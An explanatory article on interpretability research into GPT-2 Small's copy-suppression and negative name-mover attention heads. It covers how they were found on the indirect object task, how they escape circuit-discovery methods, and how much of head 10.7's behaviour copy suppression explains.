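# Copy suppression and negative name-mover heads: do they predict and correct what earlier attention heads do?

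## How does an attention head change a model's prediction?

A transformer language model predicts the next word of a text by passing the text through a stack of layers. Each layer contains several attention heads, which select earlier positions in the text and copy transformed information from them to the current position. GPT-2 Small, which OpenAI released in 2019, has 12 layers with 12 heads each.

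Some attention heads raise the score of a word that has already appeared in the text, and some later heads lower its score. For example, the sentence "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" should continue with "Mary". On sentences like this, *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) found three heads that strongly raise the score of the right name and two that lower it. One of those two behaves the same way in ordinary prose. After "All's fair in love and", earlier components favour a second "love", and the head lowers its score, which makes "war" more likely. *Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2023) named this behaviour after its effect. It looks like one part of a network predicting and correcting another, which is similar to an attention schema, a simplified predictive model that a system keeps of its own attention and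 uses to control it. How far the similarity goes depends on what information about one head can reach another.

### Tokens, logits and the residual stream

A model first splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary (about 50,000 in GPT-2). It looks up a vector for each token, a list of 768 numbers in GPT-2 Small, and adds a second vector that encodes the token's position. The result is the start of a running sum. Each layer has attention heads followed by an MLP, a feedforward block that works on one position at a time. Every head and every MLP reads from the sum, computes a new vector of the same length and adds it to the sum. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this sum the residual stream and describes it as a channel that all layers use to pass information to one another, and that does no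 processing of its own.

At the last position of the text, the stream ends up as

x_final = x₀ + (sum of all head outputs) + (sum of all MLP outputs)

where x₀ is the starting vector. The model multiplies x_final by the unembedding matrix W_U to get a logit, or raw score, for each token in the vocabulary. The matrix has one column per token, and a token's logit is the dot product of the stream with that column. The column is the token's unembedding direction. A component that writes a vector along this direction raises the token's logit, and one that writes against it lowers the logit. A vector at right angles to it has no direct influence on that token at all.

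The softmax function then turns logits ℓ into probabilities:

P(t) = exp(ℓₜ) / Σᵤ exp(ℓᵤ)

Adding the same constant to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged, so the probabilities depend only on the differences between logits. Wang and colleagues therefore scored GPT-2 Small by the right name's logit minus the wrong name's. This gap averaged 3.56 over 100,000 sentences, and a gap of that size makes the right name about 35 times as likely as the wrong one. The right name received only 49% of the probability on average, because many other words could follow "gave a drink to".

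One step is missing from this account. Before a head, an MLP or the unembedding reads the stream, GPT-2 applies layer norm, which Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, write as

LN(z) = ((z − μ) / σ) ⊙ γ + β

Here μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the entries of z, γ and β are learned vectors, and ⊙ multiplies entry by entry. In the formulas below, x is the stream after this step.

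### Where a head reads and what it writes

Take a head at work on position i. From the stream there it computes a query, qᵢ = xᵢW_Q. From each position j up to and including i it computes a key, kⱼ = xⱼW_K. In GPT-2 Small, queries and keys are 64 numbers long. The dot product of query and key gives a matching score, and a softmax over the positions turns the scores into attention weights:

aᵢⱼ = softmaxⱼ(qᵢ · kⱼ / √d_h) = softmaxⱼ(xᵢ W_Q W_Kᵀ xⱼᵀ / √d_h)

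where d_h is the length of the query. The weights make up the head's attention pattern, or its routing. The head also computes a value vector xⱼW_V at each position, averages the values using the weights, and passes the average through an output matrix W_O:

output at i = Σⱼ aᵢⱼ xⱼ W_V W_O

W_Q and W_K matter only through their product, so researchers treat them as a single object, the QK circuit. W_V and W_O likewise form the OV circuit. The QK circuit determines where the head attends, and the OV circuit determines what it writes once it attends there. To illustrate this separation, Elhage and colleagues imagine running a model without MLPs, recording every attention pattern, and then running it again with those patterns fixed. If we ignore layer norm, the logits in the second run are a linear function of the input tokens.

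Attention weights are never negative, so whether a head raises or lowers the score of a word it attends to depends on its OV circuit. To lower the score, the head must attend to the word, often strongly, and the OV circuit must turn the information at that position into a vector that points against the word's unembedding direction. A head that promotes "Mary" and one that demotes it can therefore have very similar attention patterns.

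This difference in sign is visible in the weights. Multiplying the embedding matrix, the OV circuit and the unembedding matrix gives a table of how attending to each token changes the logit of every token, with about 2.5 billion entries for a vocabulary of 50,000. The diagonal holds each token's effect on its own logit. These entries tend to be positive for a copying head and negative for a suppressing one. In small models, copying heads are more common than suppressing ones. Elhage and colleagues judged 10 of the 12 heads in a one-layer model to be copying heads.

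Because attention weights must sum to one, a head with nothing to match must still attend somewhere. It often attends to a default token, such as the first in the text, whose value vector is small, so a large attention weight can produce almost no output.

### How one head can depend on another

A later head reads a residual stream that earlier heads have already added to, so its queries, keys and values can all depend on what they wrote. Elhage and colleagues call these three cases Q-, K- and V-composition. Heads in the same layer run in parallel and cannot read one another's output. In GPT-2 Small, head 10.7 (layer 10, head 7, both numbered from zero) is one of the two heads that push against the right name. It can read what heads 9.6 and 9.9 wrote but nothing from head 10.0. The other, head 11.10, is one layer later and can read what all four of these heads wrote.

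The standard example of K-composition is the induction head, which continues a repeated sequence. Suppose a text begins with "Nathan", which GPT-2 splits into "N" and "athan", and a later sentence starts with "N". An early head has written into the residual stream at "athan" that the preceding token was "N". The induction head's key at "athan" encodes this information, its query at the second "N" matches that key, and its OV circuit raises the logit of "athan". In *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching*, Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues (2023) tested this minimal account on a two-layer model and found that it explained 28.2% of the induction heads' effect on the model's loss. The figure rose to 48.6% when they also let the induction heads read the outputs of other first-layer heads at the relevant positions.

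The name task provides an example of Q-composition. Four heads in layers 7 and 8 write a signal at the end of the sentence, and the queries of the name-promoting heads depend on it. When Wang and colleagues replaced that signal with the one from a sentence about three unrelated people, the name-promoting heads attended more to the first "John". The signal has two parts, which name to avoid and where that name appeared. Position mattered more, with a coefficient of 2.31 against 0.99 for the name in a simple additive fit to the logit difference.

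V-composition changes what the later head moves without changing its attention pattern. If one head moves information from position 3 to position 7, and a second moves it from position 7 to position 12, the pair behaves like a single head that moves information from position 3 to position 12.

In all of these cases, the later head doesn't receive the earlier head's attention pattern. The earlier head uses the weights aᵢⱼ to scale the values and adds up the result. Only this output enters the stream, where it mixes with the output of every other component. Different patterns can also produce the same output. If two positions have identical values, splitting attention equally between them produces the same vector as putting all of it on one.

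A later head can respond to an earlier head's routing only to the extent that the earlier head's output contains information about it. This also holds for the position signal in the name task. A later head there depends on where a word stood, but OV circuits write that position into the residual stream as content, like any other information.

### Measuring what a head contributes

The final stream is a sum, so if we treat the division in layer norm as fixed for a given text, each token's logit splits into one contribution per component, plus a constant. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, call a component's contribution to the correct next token's logit its direct effect. This is the dot product of the component's output with that token's unembedding direction, scaled to account for layer norm. The same calculation works for any other token.

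Direct effect leaves out everything a component does through later components. It therefore misses the contribution of the four heads in layers 7 and 8, which matter a great deal on the name task but work by changing other heads' queries. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, add that this kind of readout gets worse with distance from the unembedding. They think this explains why earlier searches for compensating components found them only in late layers.

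A related tool, the logit lens, applies the unembedding to the stream partway through the network, as if the model stopped there. McDougall and colleagues applied it to the stream that head 10.7 reads, to check which tokens the model already favoured. In the first few layers the lens often gives meaningless results, because early components need not write in the directions that the unembedding reads.

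Direct effects and the logit lens describe a run in which nothing has been changed. To find out what depends on a component, researchers ablate it, which means they replace its output and let the rest of the model continue running. They usually use one of three replacements.

- Zero ablation substitutes a vector of zeros. Wang and colleagues found the results noisy and object that zero is an arbitrary value, because later components may rely on the head's average output as a kind of constant.
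- Mean ablation substitutes the head's average output over some set of texts. On the name task they averaged over sentences with three unrelated names, which keeps the fact that the head writes a name and removes which name it is.
- Resample ablation substitutes the output that the same head produced on another text.

The choice of ablation method matters because the three methods can have very different effects. Ahmad and colleagues place all three on a single scale of signal strength, where +1 is the component's normal activation, −1 is its activation on a matched text with the opposite answer, and 0 is the midpoint. If a neuron's activation is 4 on a true statement and 2 on the matching false one, the midpoint is 3. Setting the activation to zero then puts it at −3 on the scale, which reverses the signal and triples its strength instead of removing it.

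Ablation shows a component's total influence without showing the route it takes. Path patching isolates a route. In the version that Wang and colleagues introduced, the experimenter

1. runs the model on the original text and on an altered text, and stores all activations;
2. runs the original text again with one head, the sender, set to its output on the altered text and every other head held at its original output, and records what a chosen receiver, such as a later head's query, would now be;
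3. runs the original text a last time with the recorded value in the receiver, and lets everything after it recompute.

The change in the logit difference measures how much the route from sender to receiver matters. If the receiver is the final stream, the result only approximates the sender's direct effect, because MLPs recompute in the second step and the "direct" route includes paths through them. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues generalised the method to any set of routes by giving each route its own copy of the input and altering only some of the copies.

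### A worked example

Suppose two heads write along the direction for one token. The first adds 3 to the token's logit, and the second, in a later layer, adds −1. Nothing else contributes, so the logit is 2. An experimenter then removes the first head by zero ablation, and layer norm's divisor does not change.

| | First head | Second head | Logit | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intact model | +3 | −1 | +2 | |
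| First head removed, second head's output fixed | 0 | −1 | −1 | −3 |
| First head removed, second head partly dependent on it | 0 | −0.4 | −0.4 | −2.4 |
| First head removed, second head wholly dependent on it | 0 | 0 | 0 | −2 |

If the second head's output stays fixed, the logit falls by 3, which is the first head's direct effect. The output may stay fixed because the second head reads nothing from the first, or because the experimenter holds it at its recorded value.

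In the last row, the second head always writes minus one third of whatever the first head writes. When the first head is removed, the second writes nothing, so the logit falls by only 2. Rushing and Nanda define self-repair as the change in the logit minus the change in direct effect, which is −2 − (−3) = +1 in this case, even though the second head follows the same rule before and after the removal. In the row above, the second head's −1 is the sum of a constant −0.4 and −0.2 times the first head's output, so self-repair is 0.6.

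The intact model has the same direct effects, +3 and −1, in all three cases, so we can't tell from them whether the second head writes −1 because of the first head's output or would have written it anyway.

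## How were heads that oppose the right answer found?

Wang and colleagues found the two opposing heads, 10.7 and 11.10, while working out how GPT-2 Small completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". They measured how each of the model's 144 heads directly affects the choice of name, including whether the effect was positive or negative.

### The name task

The task is called indirect object identification. The first clause names two people, the second repeats one of them as the giver, and the next word should be the other name, the indirect object of "gave". Wang and colleagues generated sentences from 15 templates and 100 English first names, varying which name came first. GPT-2 Small gave the right name a higher logit than the repeated name in 99.3% of cases, and the mean logit difference was 3.56.

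One can solve the task by listing the names in the text, discarding any name that occurs twice, and outputting the one that remains. Both candidates, "Mary" and "John", are names that occur in the text, so a component that raises both equally doesn't change the logit difference between them.

### How the model arrives at "Mary"

A circuit is a subset of a model's components that can still perform a task with the rest of the model ablated. The circuit for the name task has 26 attention heads. Wang and colleagues traced it backwards from the output, looking at each stage for earlier heads that influenced the ones they had already found. The main steps, in the order the model runs them, are as follows.

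1. At the second "John", heads 0.1 and 3.0 attend to the first "John". These are duplicate-token heads. Two induction heads, 5.5 and 6.9, attend instead to "went", the word after the first "John", and rely on heads 2.2 and 4.11 to find it. Both groups write information about where the first "John" stood.
2. At the final "to", heads 7.3, 7.9, 8.6 and 8.10 attend to the second "John" (with an average weight of 0.51) and copy this information forward. These are the S-inhibition heads, where S stands for the subject, "John".
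3. Also at the final "to", the name mover heads 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0 read the S-inhibition heads' output into their queries. As a result they attend mostly to "Mary" (0.59 on average), and their OV circuits raise the logit of whichever name they attend to.

The S-inhibition heads' signal carries both the repeated name (the token signal) and the position of its first occurrence (the position signal). To separate the two, Wang and colleagues ran the model on the original sentence but replaced these heads' outputs with their outputs on altered sentences. Using random names in the same positions scrambles the token signal but preserves the position signal, and it lowered the logit difference from 3.55 to 2.45. Other altered sentences, such as "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to", kept the repeated name but moved its first occurrence to the other slot. With outputs from these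 sentences, the logit difference was −0.99, so the model favored "John" even though its input had not changed. Reversing both signals gave −3.16, almost as large as the normal difference but with the opposite sign.

The position signal seems to encode the distance between the two occurrences of "John". Substituting outputs from sentences with a longer opening but the same distance left the logit difference at 3.57. The signal also seems to come from the heads in step 1. Replacing those heads' outputs with ones that carried an altered position caused a drop at least 88% as large as altering the S-inhibition heads directly. Using outputs with a different name in the same positions caused a drop less than 8% as large.

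If the model depends on detecting the repeated name, repeating both names should cause more errors. Wang and colleagues tested this by adding a sentence about Mary, such as "Mary had a good day", between the two clauses, so that both names occurred twice. The model wrongly ranked "John" above "Mary" 23.4% of the time, compared with 0.7% on the ordinary task. When the added sentence was about John instead, the error rate was 0.4%, so the extra sentence alone did not cause the errors.

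The circuit is only a partial account. When everything outside it is mean-ablated, the logit difference is 3.10, or 87% of the full model's. Wang and colleagues also searched for sets of heads whose removal would affect the circuit and the full model differently, and the two sometimes differed by up to 3.09. They did not work out what the MLPs do, although removing all the MLPs after the first makes the model prefer the wrong name.

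### Two heads with the opposite sign

Wang and colleagues found the name movers and the opposing heads in the same experiment. For each head, they patched the direct path to the final residual stream using sentences about three unrelated people, which removes the head's information about which name is right. The logit difference fell sharply for heads 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0 but rose for heads 10.7 and 11.10, which means that the normal output of 10.7 and 11.10 favours "John" over "Mary".

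A head could lower the logit difference either by attending to "John" and copying it or by attending to "Mary" and writing against it. To tell these apart, Wang and colleagues calculated what each head would write if it attended entirely to a given name. They took the residual stream at the name after the first MLP, multiplied it by the head's OV circuit and the unembedding, and checked whether the name was among the five tokens with the highest logits. A head's copy score is the share of names that pass this test. It was above 95% for all three name movers and below 20% for an average head. For heads 10.7 and 11.10, they reversed the sign of the OV circuit first, and the resulting negative copy score was 98%, against 12% for an average head. The two heads therefore attend to names much as name movers do, but write against them. Wang and colleagues named them negative name mover heads.

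Later work supports this similarity. *Weights Read and Write Features* (2026) splits the model's weight matrices into small components and finds that head 11.10's attention from "to" to "Mary" depends on the signal from S-inhibition head 8.6, which also steers the name movers.

Removing the two heads one at a time understates their combined effect. The circuit's logit difference rises from 3.10 to 3.13 without 11.10, to 3.27 without 10.7, and to 4.07 without both. The joint effect of 0.97 is almost five times the sum of the separate effects, so each head probably suppresses more when the other is missing. Their effect also depends on the heads they oppose. *Mechanistic Tomography* (2026) removed name movers, backup heads (which take over copying when the name movers are gone) and negative name movers in various combinations, and found that the interaction between name movers and negative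 name movers was the strongest.

Wang and colleagues guessed that training produces heads that make the right answer less likely because they help the model to hedge. Training penalises a model by −log P, where P is the probability it gave to the word that actually came next. If a model raises its probability for "Mary" from 0.90 to 0.99 and "Mary" comes next, the penalty falls by about 0.10. If another word comes next, and all the other words have lost probability in proportion, the penalty rises by about 2.30. A head that holds back confident copying could therefore reduce the average penalty even if the copied word is usually right. The name task can't be used to test this, because the copied name is right in every sentence, but later studies tested it on ordinary text.

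### An earlier sighting in larger models

Olsson, Elhage and colleagues had already found heads of this kind in a different setting before the name-task study. In *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (March 2022), they scored the heads of 34 language models on repeated sequences of random tokens. The prefix-matching score measured how much a head attends to the token that followed the current token the last time it appeared. The copying score measured whether the head raises the logit of the token it attends to. An induction head scores high on both.

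In models with more than 16 layers, a few heads had high prefix-matching scores and negative copying scores. When "Mr" appears again after "Mr Darcy", such a head attends to "Darcy" and makes the model less likely to predict it. Olsson and colleagues called these "anti-copying prefix-search" heads and listed them as an unexplained curiosity. McDougall and colleagues later called them anti-induction heads.

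Early evidence suggested that the negative name movers belong to the same family. Wang and colleagues ran GPT-2 Small on 100 random tokens followed by the same 100 tokens again. The name movers tended to raise the logit of the correct next token, and the negative name movers lowered it. These sequences have no grammar and hardly any names, so the negative name movers can't be opposing only indirect objects.

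McDougall and colleagues then compared the two behaviours across several families of models, giving each head an anti-induction score on repeated random tokens and a copy-suppression score on the name task. Among heads with positive scores on both, the two scores were strongly correlated. The restriction to positive scores weakens this evidence, because it leaves out any head that suppresses on one task and copies on the other. In GPT-2 Small, head 10.7 ranked first on both scores among all 144 heads, so the restriction doesn't affect that result.

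A head could get a high anti-induction score without searching for repeated prefixes itself. On a repeated sequence, induction heads in earlier layers promote the token that came next last time. A later head that lowers the score of any promoted token it finds in the text would then attend to the same place as the induction heads and counteract their effect. McDougall and colleagues take the correlation as a sign that an apparently task-specific algorithm can be one case of a more general behaviour.

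### Why searches for helpful components miss these heads

Many methods for finding circuits look for the components a model needs to do a task well. By that standard, a head that makes the answer worse looks irrelevant, or even like a fault to leave out. Wang and colleagues built a simpler circuit with no negative name movers or backup heads, and its logit difference was within 0.1 of the full model's. The circuit that included these heads was off by 0.46. Matching the model's score is therefore poor evidence that a circuit contains all the parts the model uses, because the effects of leaving out a helpful head and an opposing head can cancel out.

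Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023) automated the search in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*. Their algorithm, ACDC, starts with the whole network and works backwards from the output, trying to remove each connection between components. It discards the connection if a chosen measure gets worse by less than a threshold. When they used the logit difference as the measure, ACDC didn't find the negative name movers at any threshold. We should expect this, because removing a connection that lowers the logit difference improves the measure, so ACDC discards that connection whatever the threshold.

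Their preferred measure was the KL divergence between the full model's probabilities P and the reduced model's probabilities Q:

D(P‖Q) = Σₜ P(t) log(P(t) / Q(t))

This measure is zero when the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise, so it penalizes the reduced model for an unwanted gain in confidence as well as for a loss. At a threshold of 0.0575, the search returned nine heads, all in Wang and colleagues' circuit, but missed 10.7 and 11.10. At 0.00398 it found both, along with many heads that the earlier study had not reported, such as 9.2 and 11.11. Conmy and colleagues regard these extra heads as errors, but some may have real effects, since the circuit they checked against is incomplete.

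Another method doesn't require a measure of performance. O'Neill and Bui (2024), in *Sparse Autoencoders Enable Scalable and Reliable Circuit Identification in Language Models*, trained a small network to compress the outputs of attention heads into discrete codes. They used only ten texts, five with name-task sentences and five with sentences in which a third person does the giving. They looked for heads with codes that appeared only on the name task. This method recovered the negative name movers, presumably because their output changes with the task just as a name mover's does. It doesn't show whether a head helps or opposes the right answer, so a signed measurement is still necessary.

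Benchmarks now treat the two aims separately. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, include the name task among four standard tests of circuit-finding methods. They define the faithfulness of a circuit C as

f(C) = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(N) − m(∅))

where m is the logit difference, N is the full model and ∅ is the model with every component ablated. One of their metrics, CPR, averages f over circuits of different sizes and rewards high values. The other, CMD, averages the distance between f and 1, so it penalises a circuit that outperforms the model.

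These metrics treat opposing heads differently, as Wang and colleagues' figures show. If we take m(∅) to be zero for simplicity, their circuit has f = 3.10/3.56 = 0.87 with its two negative heads and f = 4.07/3.56 = 1.14 without them. CPR gives the higher score to the circuit without them. CMD gives both circuits nearly the same score, since one is 0.13 below the target of 1 and the other is 0.14 above it.

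Circuits that score well on CPR can overshoot by much more than this. *BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task* (Nikankin, Arad and colleagues, 2025) reports a CPR of 2.49 for a standard method on GPT-2 Small's name task, meaning that its circuits recovered, on average, about two and a half times the effect they were supposed to explain. The method ranks connections by signed score, so it leaves those that oppose the answer until last.

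Ranking connections by absolute score, as is usual for CMD, adds the opposing ones early but can add too many. In *Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way* (2026), several circuits of fewer than 1,000 connections chosen this way did worse than a model with every connection corrupted. *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (2025) objects to CMD because a method that correctly identifies strong negative components includes them in its small circuits and gets a worse score as a result.

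Nikankin and colleagues compromise by reserving a fixed share of each circuit for the most helpful connections and choosing the rest by absolute score. On their validation sentences for GPT-2 Small, this lowered CMD from 0.041 to 0.022. They also found that, across ten samples of name-task data, 9.1% of GPT-2 Small's connections had a positive score in some samples and a negative score in others.

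## How does a copy-suppression head work?

McDougall and colleagues break copy suppression into three steps. At the end of "All's fair in love and", the steps are as follows.

1. Components in earlier layers raise the logit of "love", a word that has already appeared in the text.
2. The query that head 10.7 computes at "and" matches its key at "love", so the head attends back to "love".
3. The head's OV circuit turns the information at "love" into a vector that points against the unembedding direction of "love", and that logit falls.

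The head raises the probability of "war" only by suppressing "love". Suppose the model would otherwise give "love" a probability of 0.5, "war" 0.3 and all other words 0.2. If the head lowers the logit of "love" by 1, the softmax lowers the probability of "love" to 0.27 and raises that of "war" to 0.44, and the penalty when "war" comes next falls from 1.20 to 0.82. The head can therefore improve a prediction without any information about the right answer, as long as the word it suppresses is wrong. If the phrase had continued with "love", the same three steps would have made the prediction worse.

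McDougall and colleagues looked for these steps in OpenWebText, an open reconstruction of the web pages on which OpenAI trained GPT-2. They mean-ablated head 10.7 and ranked the model's predictions by how much the loss (−log P) rose. They then sampled from the top 5%, which accounted for half of the head's total benefit. They counted a case as copy suppression if a word from the text was among the model's ten most likely continuations just before the head, was one of the two tokens the head attended to most, and was among the ten tokens whose logits the head lowered most. All three conditions held in 80% of the sample. In one case, earlier components favour a second "Adobe" after "Millions of Adobe users picked easy-to-guess", where the right word is "passwords". In another, they favour "cocaine" after "successfully stopped cocaine and", where the right word is "alcohol".

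Most of the head's benefit comes from its direct effect on the logits. Removing that effect raised the average loss (about 3.03) by 0.0102, while removing only the head's influence on later components raised it by 0.0016. The tests below therefore concentrate on the direct effect.

### What the head writes

The weights show what the head would do with any token in the vocabulary, including tokens that rarely occur in a sample of text. To read this off, McDougall and colleagues needed a vector that stands for one token and nothing else. The embedding is the obvious choice, but GPT-2 seems to stop relying on it early. When they subtracted the embedding from the residual stream just after the first MLP, the average loss on 3,000 documents fell slightly, from 3.047 to 3.044. They therefore used the first MLP's output for the token on its own, which they call the effective embedding. If E is a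 matrix with one effective embedding per row, the head's OV circuit gives the table

M_OV = E W_V W_O W_U

The row for "love" lists how much every token's logit would change, before layer norm's scaling, if the head attended only to a position that held "love" and no other information. The diagonal entry is the effect of "love" on its own logit, and in a suppressing head it should be one of the most negative in the row.

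The diagonal entry was among the ten most negative of the roughly 50,000 entries in its row for 84.70% of tokens, compared with 0.02% expected in a table of random numbers. It was in the lowest 5% of the row for 98.86% of tokens, but this is a much weaker condition because 5% of the vocabulary is about 2,500 tokens.

In real text, the head attends to several positions at once, and each position holds information from its context as well as its own token. McDougall and colleagues took pairs of positions in OpenWebText where the head's attention weight was above 10% and calculated the direct effect of what the head moved from one to the other. The attended token was among the ten most suppressed in 78.24% of these pairs. This is close to the figure calculated from the model's weights, so the idealised calculation is a good approximation of what the head writes in practice.

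Elhelo and Geva (2024), in *Inferring Functionality of Attention Heads from their Parameters*, reached the same result for names in a separate study that used only model weights. They built a similar table for every head in several models, using the plain embedding matrix instead of effective embeddings. They scored each head by the share of word pairs for which attending to the first word strongly promotes the second, and reversed the signs to find suppression. In GPT-2 Small, they classified both 10.7 and 11.10 as suppressing the names they attend to. Their threshold was low, at 15% of pairs, but the result shows that the finding doesn't depend on the choice of embedding.

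### Related words and words that escape

The token that the head suppresses most is often a different form of the one it attends to. GPT-2's vocabulary has separate entries for "prison" and "prisons", for "VR" with and without a leading space, and for "Wrap" and "wrapping". McDougall and colleagues found that in 42.00% of pairs, the attended token was among the ten most suppressed but not the most suppressed. In 90% of these cases, a fixed set of rules linked the most suppressed token to the attended one. The rules cover capitalization, leading spaces, plurals, shared roots, and words that the tokenizer splits differently in different places.

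For example, a text about "America's private prisons" later reaches "the biggest private", and earlier components favour "prison" as the next word. Head 10.7 attends to "prisons" and suppresses "prison". In a recipe that begins "Wrap up the salmon fillets", it attends to "Wrap" and suppresses "wrapping". This variation in word form affects both where the head attends and what it writes.

Related tokens have similar unembedding directions, which partly explains why a related token can be the most suppressed. A vector that points against "prisons" also points partly against "prison". But the average cosine similarity in these cases was 0.520. If the head wrote only along the attended token's direction, a related token's logit would fall about half as far as the attended token's, unless the related token's unembedding vector was much longer. The related token could then hardly be the most suppressed,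 so the OV circuit must also write against related forms in some other way.

McDougall and colleagues call this semantic copy suppression. The name is slightly too broad for the evidence, because their rules identify only forms of the same word. A head that attended to "film" and suppressed "movie" would not meet any of these rules.

Some tokens mostly escape suppression, and those the head suppresses least are nearly all function words, such as "of", "that", "their", "as", "for" and "the". With a cut-off somewhat looser than the lowest ten, 3,724 tokens escape suppression, or 7.41% of the vocabulary. A random sample of these included "plainly", "utterly" and "Before", and McDougall and colleagues note that nouns are rare among them.

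Function words may escape suppression because copying them does little to improve predictions. A text that has mentioned Beijing is much more likely to mention it again, so it helps for earlier components to copy "Beijing". An earlier "of" barely changes the chance of another, so there is little copying to suppress. Function words also tend to have shorter unembedding vectors. Every entry in the table is a dot product with one of these vectors, so a shorter vector makes an extreme entry less likely, which may account for some of the apparent escape.

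### Where the head attends

For copy suppression, the head must also attend to "love" at the moment when the model is about to predict that word. McDougall and colleagues tested this with a second table,

M_QK = W_Uᵀ W_Q W_Kᵀ Eᵀ

Each row of this matrix corresponds to a token that the model might be predicting. Earlier components promote "love" by writing along its unembedding direction, so the row for "love" uses that direction as the query. The entries in the row compare this query with the keys of all tokens in the vocabulary, which are computed from the tokens' effective embeddings. If the head attends to the token being predicted, the largest entry in each row should be on the diagonal, and it was for 95.72% of tokens.

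GPT-2 uses the same matrix to embed and unembed tokens, so the direction that predicts "love" is also the vector that represents "love" as an input. A head that only looked for earlier copies of the current word, by matching similar vectors, might therefore pass the same test, so this simpler explanation has to be ruled out.

To check this, McDougall and colleagues used effective embeddings for the queries as well as the keys. The query for "love" then represents "love" as the current word instead of the predicted one. A head that matches similar vectors should do very well, because the inputs on the two sides are identical. But the median rank of the matching key in head 10.7 was about 78, compared with 1 when the query was an unembedding direction.

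Head 3.0, which finds duplicates of the current word in the name task, showed the opposite pattern. Its median rank was 2 with effective embeddings as queries and about 1,900 with unembedding directions. Name movers did poorly with every kind of query and key tested, with a best median rank of 561. So not every attention head in GPT-2 would produce the result found for 10.7.

The test also works in GPT-2 Medium, a larger relative of the model. In the 2023 preprint of their paper, McDougall and colleagues applied it to every head in GPT-2 Medium, and the two that stood out most were among the three that most strongly oppose the right name on the name task. The version published in 2024 adds measurements on Llama-2 models with 7 and 13 billion parameters. Some heads in these models suppress copied words in ordinary text, but their direct effects are much smaller, and McDougall and colleagues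 don't claim to know how they work.

Real keys contain more than a token's identity. On the predictions where head 10.7 helped most, McDougall and colleagues kept only the part of the key's input that lay along the effective embedding, for the two tokens with the most attention. The median change in attention was −0.09, a large loss compared with the average of 0.21 for these tokens. Replacing the effective embedding with a more realistic one, computed by letting each token attend only to itself and the start-of-text marker, reduced the median loss to 0.06. The weights can be used to correctly identify which token the head looks for, but they are a less reliable guide to how much attention that token receives.

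### Removing everything except copy suppression

These tests show that the head can perform the second and third steps, but not how much of its behaviour those steps account for. To measure this, McDougall and colleagues designed an ablation that deletes everything the head does except copy suppression. If the model's predictions barely change, copy suppression accounts for most of the head's effect on them.

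Let a_DS be the attention weight from a destination position D to a source position S, and let v_S = x_S W_V W_O be the vector that the head moves from S. The head's output at D is the sum of a_DS v_S over source positions S. The ablation changes this sum in two ways.

1. It ranks the source tokens by the probability that the model already gives them at D, which the logit lens measures just before the head. It keeps the vectors v_S from the top 5% and replaces all the others with their averages. In a text of 200 tokens, ten survive.
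2. It projects each surviving vector onto the unembedding direction of its own source token, and keeps the result only if it lowers that token's logit. If û_S is a vector of length one in that direction, v_S becomes min(0, v_S · û_S) û_S.

The first change keeps only the head's output from words that the model is already predicting, and the second keeps only the part of that output that suppresses those words. In "All's fair in love and", the model already favours "love", so the first change keeps the vector for "love". The second keeps only that vector's effect along one of 768 directions. Neither change alters the attention weights a_DS.

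To score the ablation, McDougall and colleagues used the KL divergence D(π‖π_abl) between the full model's probabilities π and the probabilities π_abl after an ablation. They averaged it over OpenWebText and compared it with the average when they mean-ablated the head's whole direct effect:

share explained = 1 − D̄_CSPA / D̄_MA

CSPA stands for copy-suppression-preserving ablation and MA for mean ablation. The reduced head scored 76.9%, on a scale where 100% means that it leaves the model's predictions unchanged and 0% means that it does no better than replacing the head's direct effect with an average.

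Making only the first change gives a score of 95.2%, so nearly all of the head's effect comes from source tokens that the model already considers likely. Making only the second gives 81.1%, so most of what the ablation misses is in the content of the head's output. Semantic suppression probably explains part of the gap, because when the head attends to "prisons" to suppress "prison", the projection keeps only the part of the output that points against "prisons".

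The account also works best on the predictions that the head affects most. McDougall and colleagues divided predictions into 100 groups by how much mean ablation changed them. In the group with the largest changes, the reduced head preserved 88.1% of the effect.

### How far the 76.9% can be trusted

The paper describes its result as explaining at least 76.9% of the head's role. The preprint and the published version give the same figure, and the same results for every test above that appears in both. They also share several weaker results that make "at least" hard to defend. The table lists these beside the main result.

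| What remains of head 10.7 | Measure | Share recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Output from predicted tokens only | KL divergence | 95.2% |
| Suppression of attended tokens only | KL divergence | 81.1% |
| Both restrictions | KL divergence | 76.9% |
| Both restrictions | Average change in loss | 82% |
| Both restrictions | Average absolute change in loss | 45% |
| Attention rebuilt from unembedding directions, output unchanged | KL divergence | 25% |
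| The same, with related words and fitted adjustments | KL divergence | 61% |

The two figures for loss differ because errors can cancel in the average. If the reduced head makes one prediction slightly too good and another slightly too bad, the average change in loss may be close to zero, but the absolute change includes both errors. By that measure, copy suppression explains less than half of the head's effect on individual predictions.

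Part of the difference between 76.9% and 45% arises because KL divergence gives little weight to unlikely tokens. Suppose the full model gives the right token a probability of 0.0002 and the ablated model gives it 0.0001. The loss on that token rises by 0.69, but if the other probabilities change in proportion, the KL divergence is only about 0.00004. The ablation is particularly likely to miss such cases, because its first step discards source tokens unless the model already gives them a high probability.

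McDougall and colleagues attribute the poor result mainly to the many predictions on which the head is not very useful. Among the 1% of predictions with the most extreme changes in loss, the reduced head recovered 73.3% of the absolute change. Copy suppression thus explains the head's large effects well, but its small effects much less well. They also found that the head's direct effect makes predictions worse almost as often as it makes them better. Most heads in layers 9 to 11 also have a harmful direct effect on more than a quarter of predictions, and heads 8.10 and 9.5 are harmful on a majority, although both help on average.

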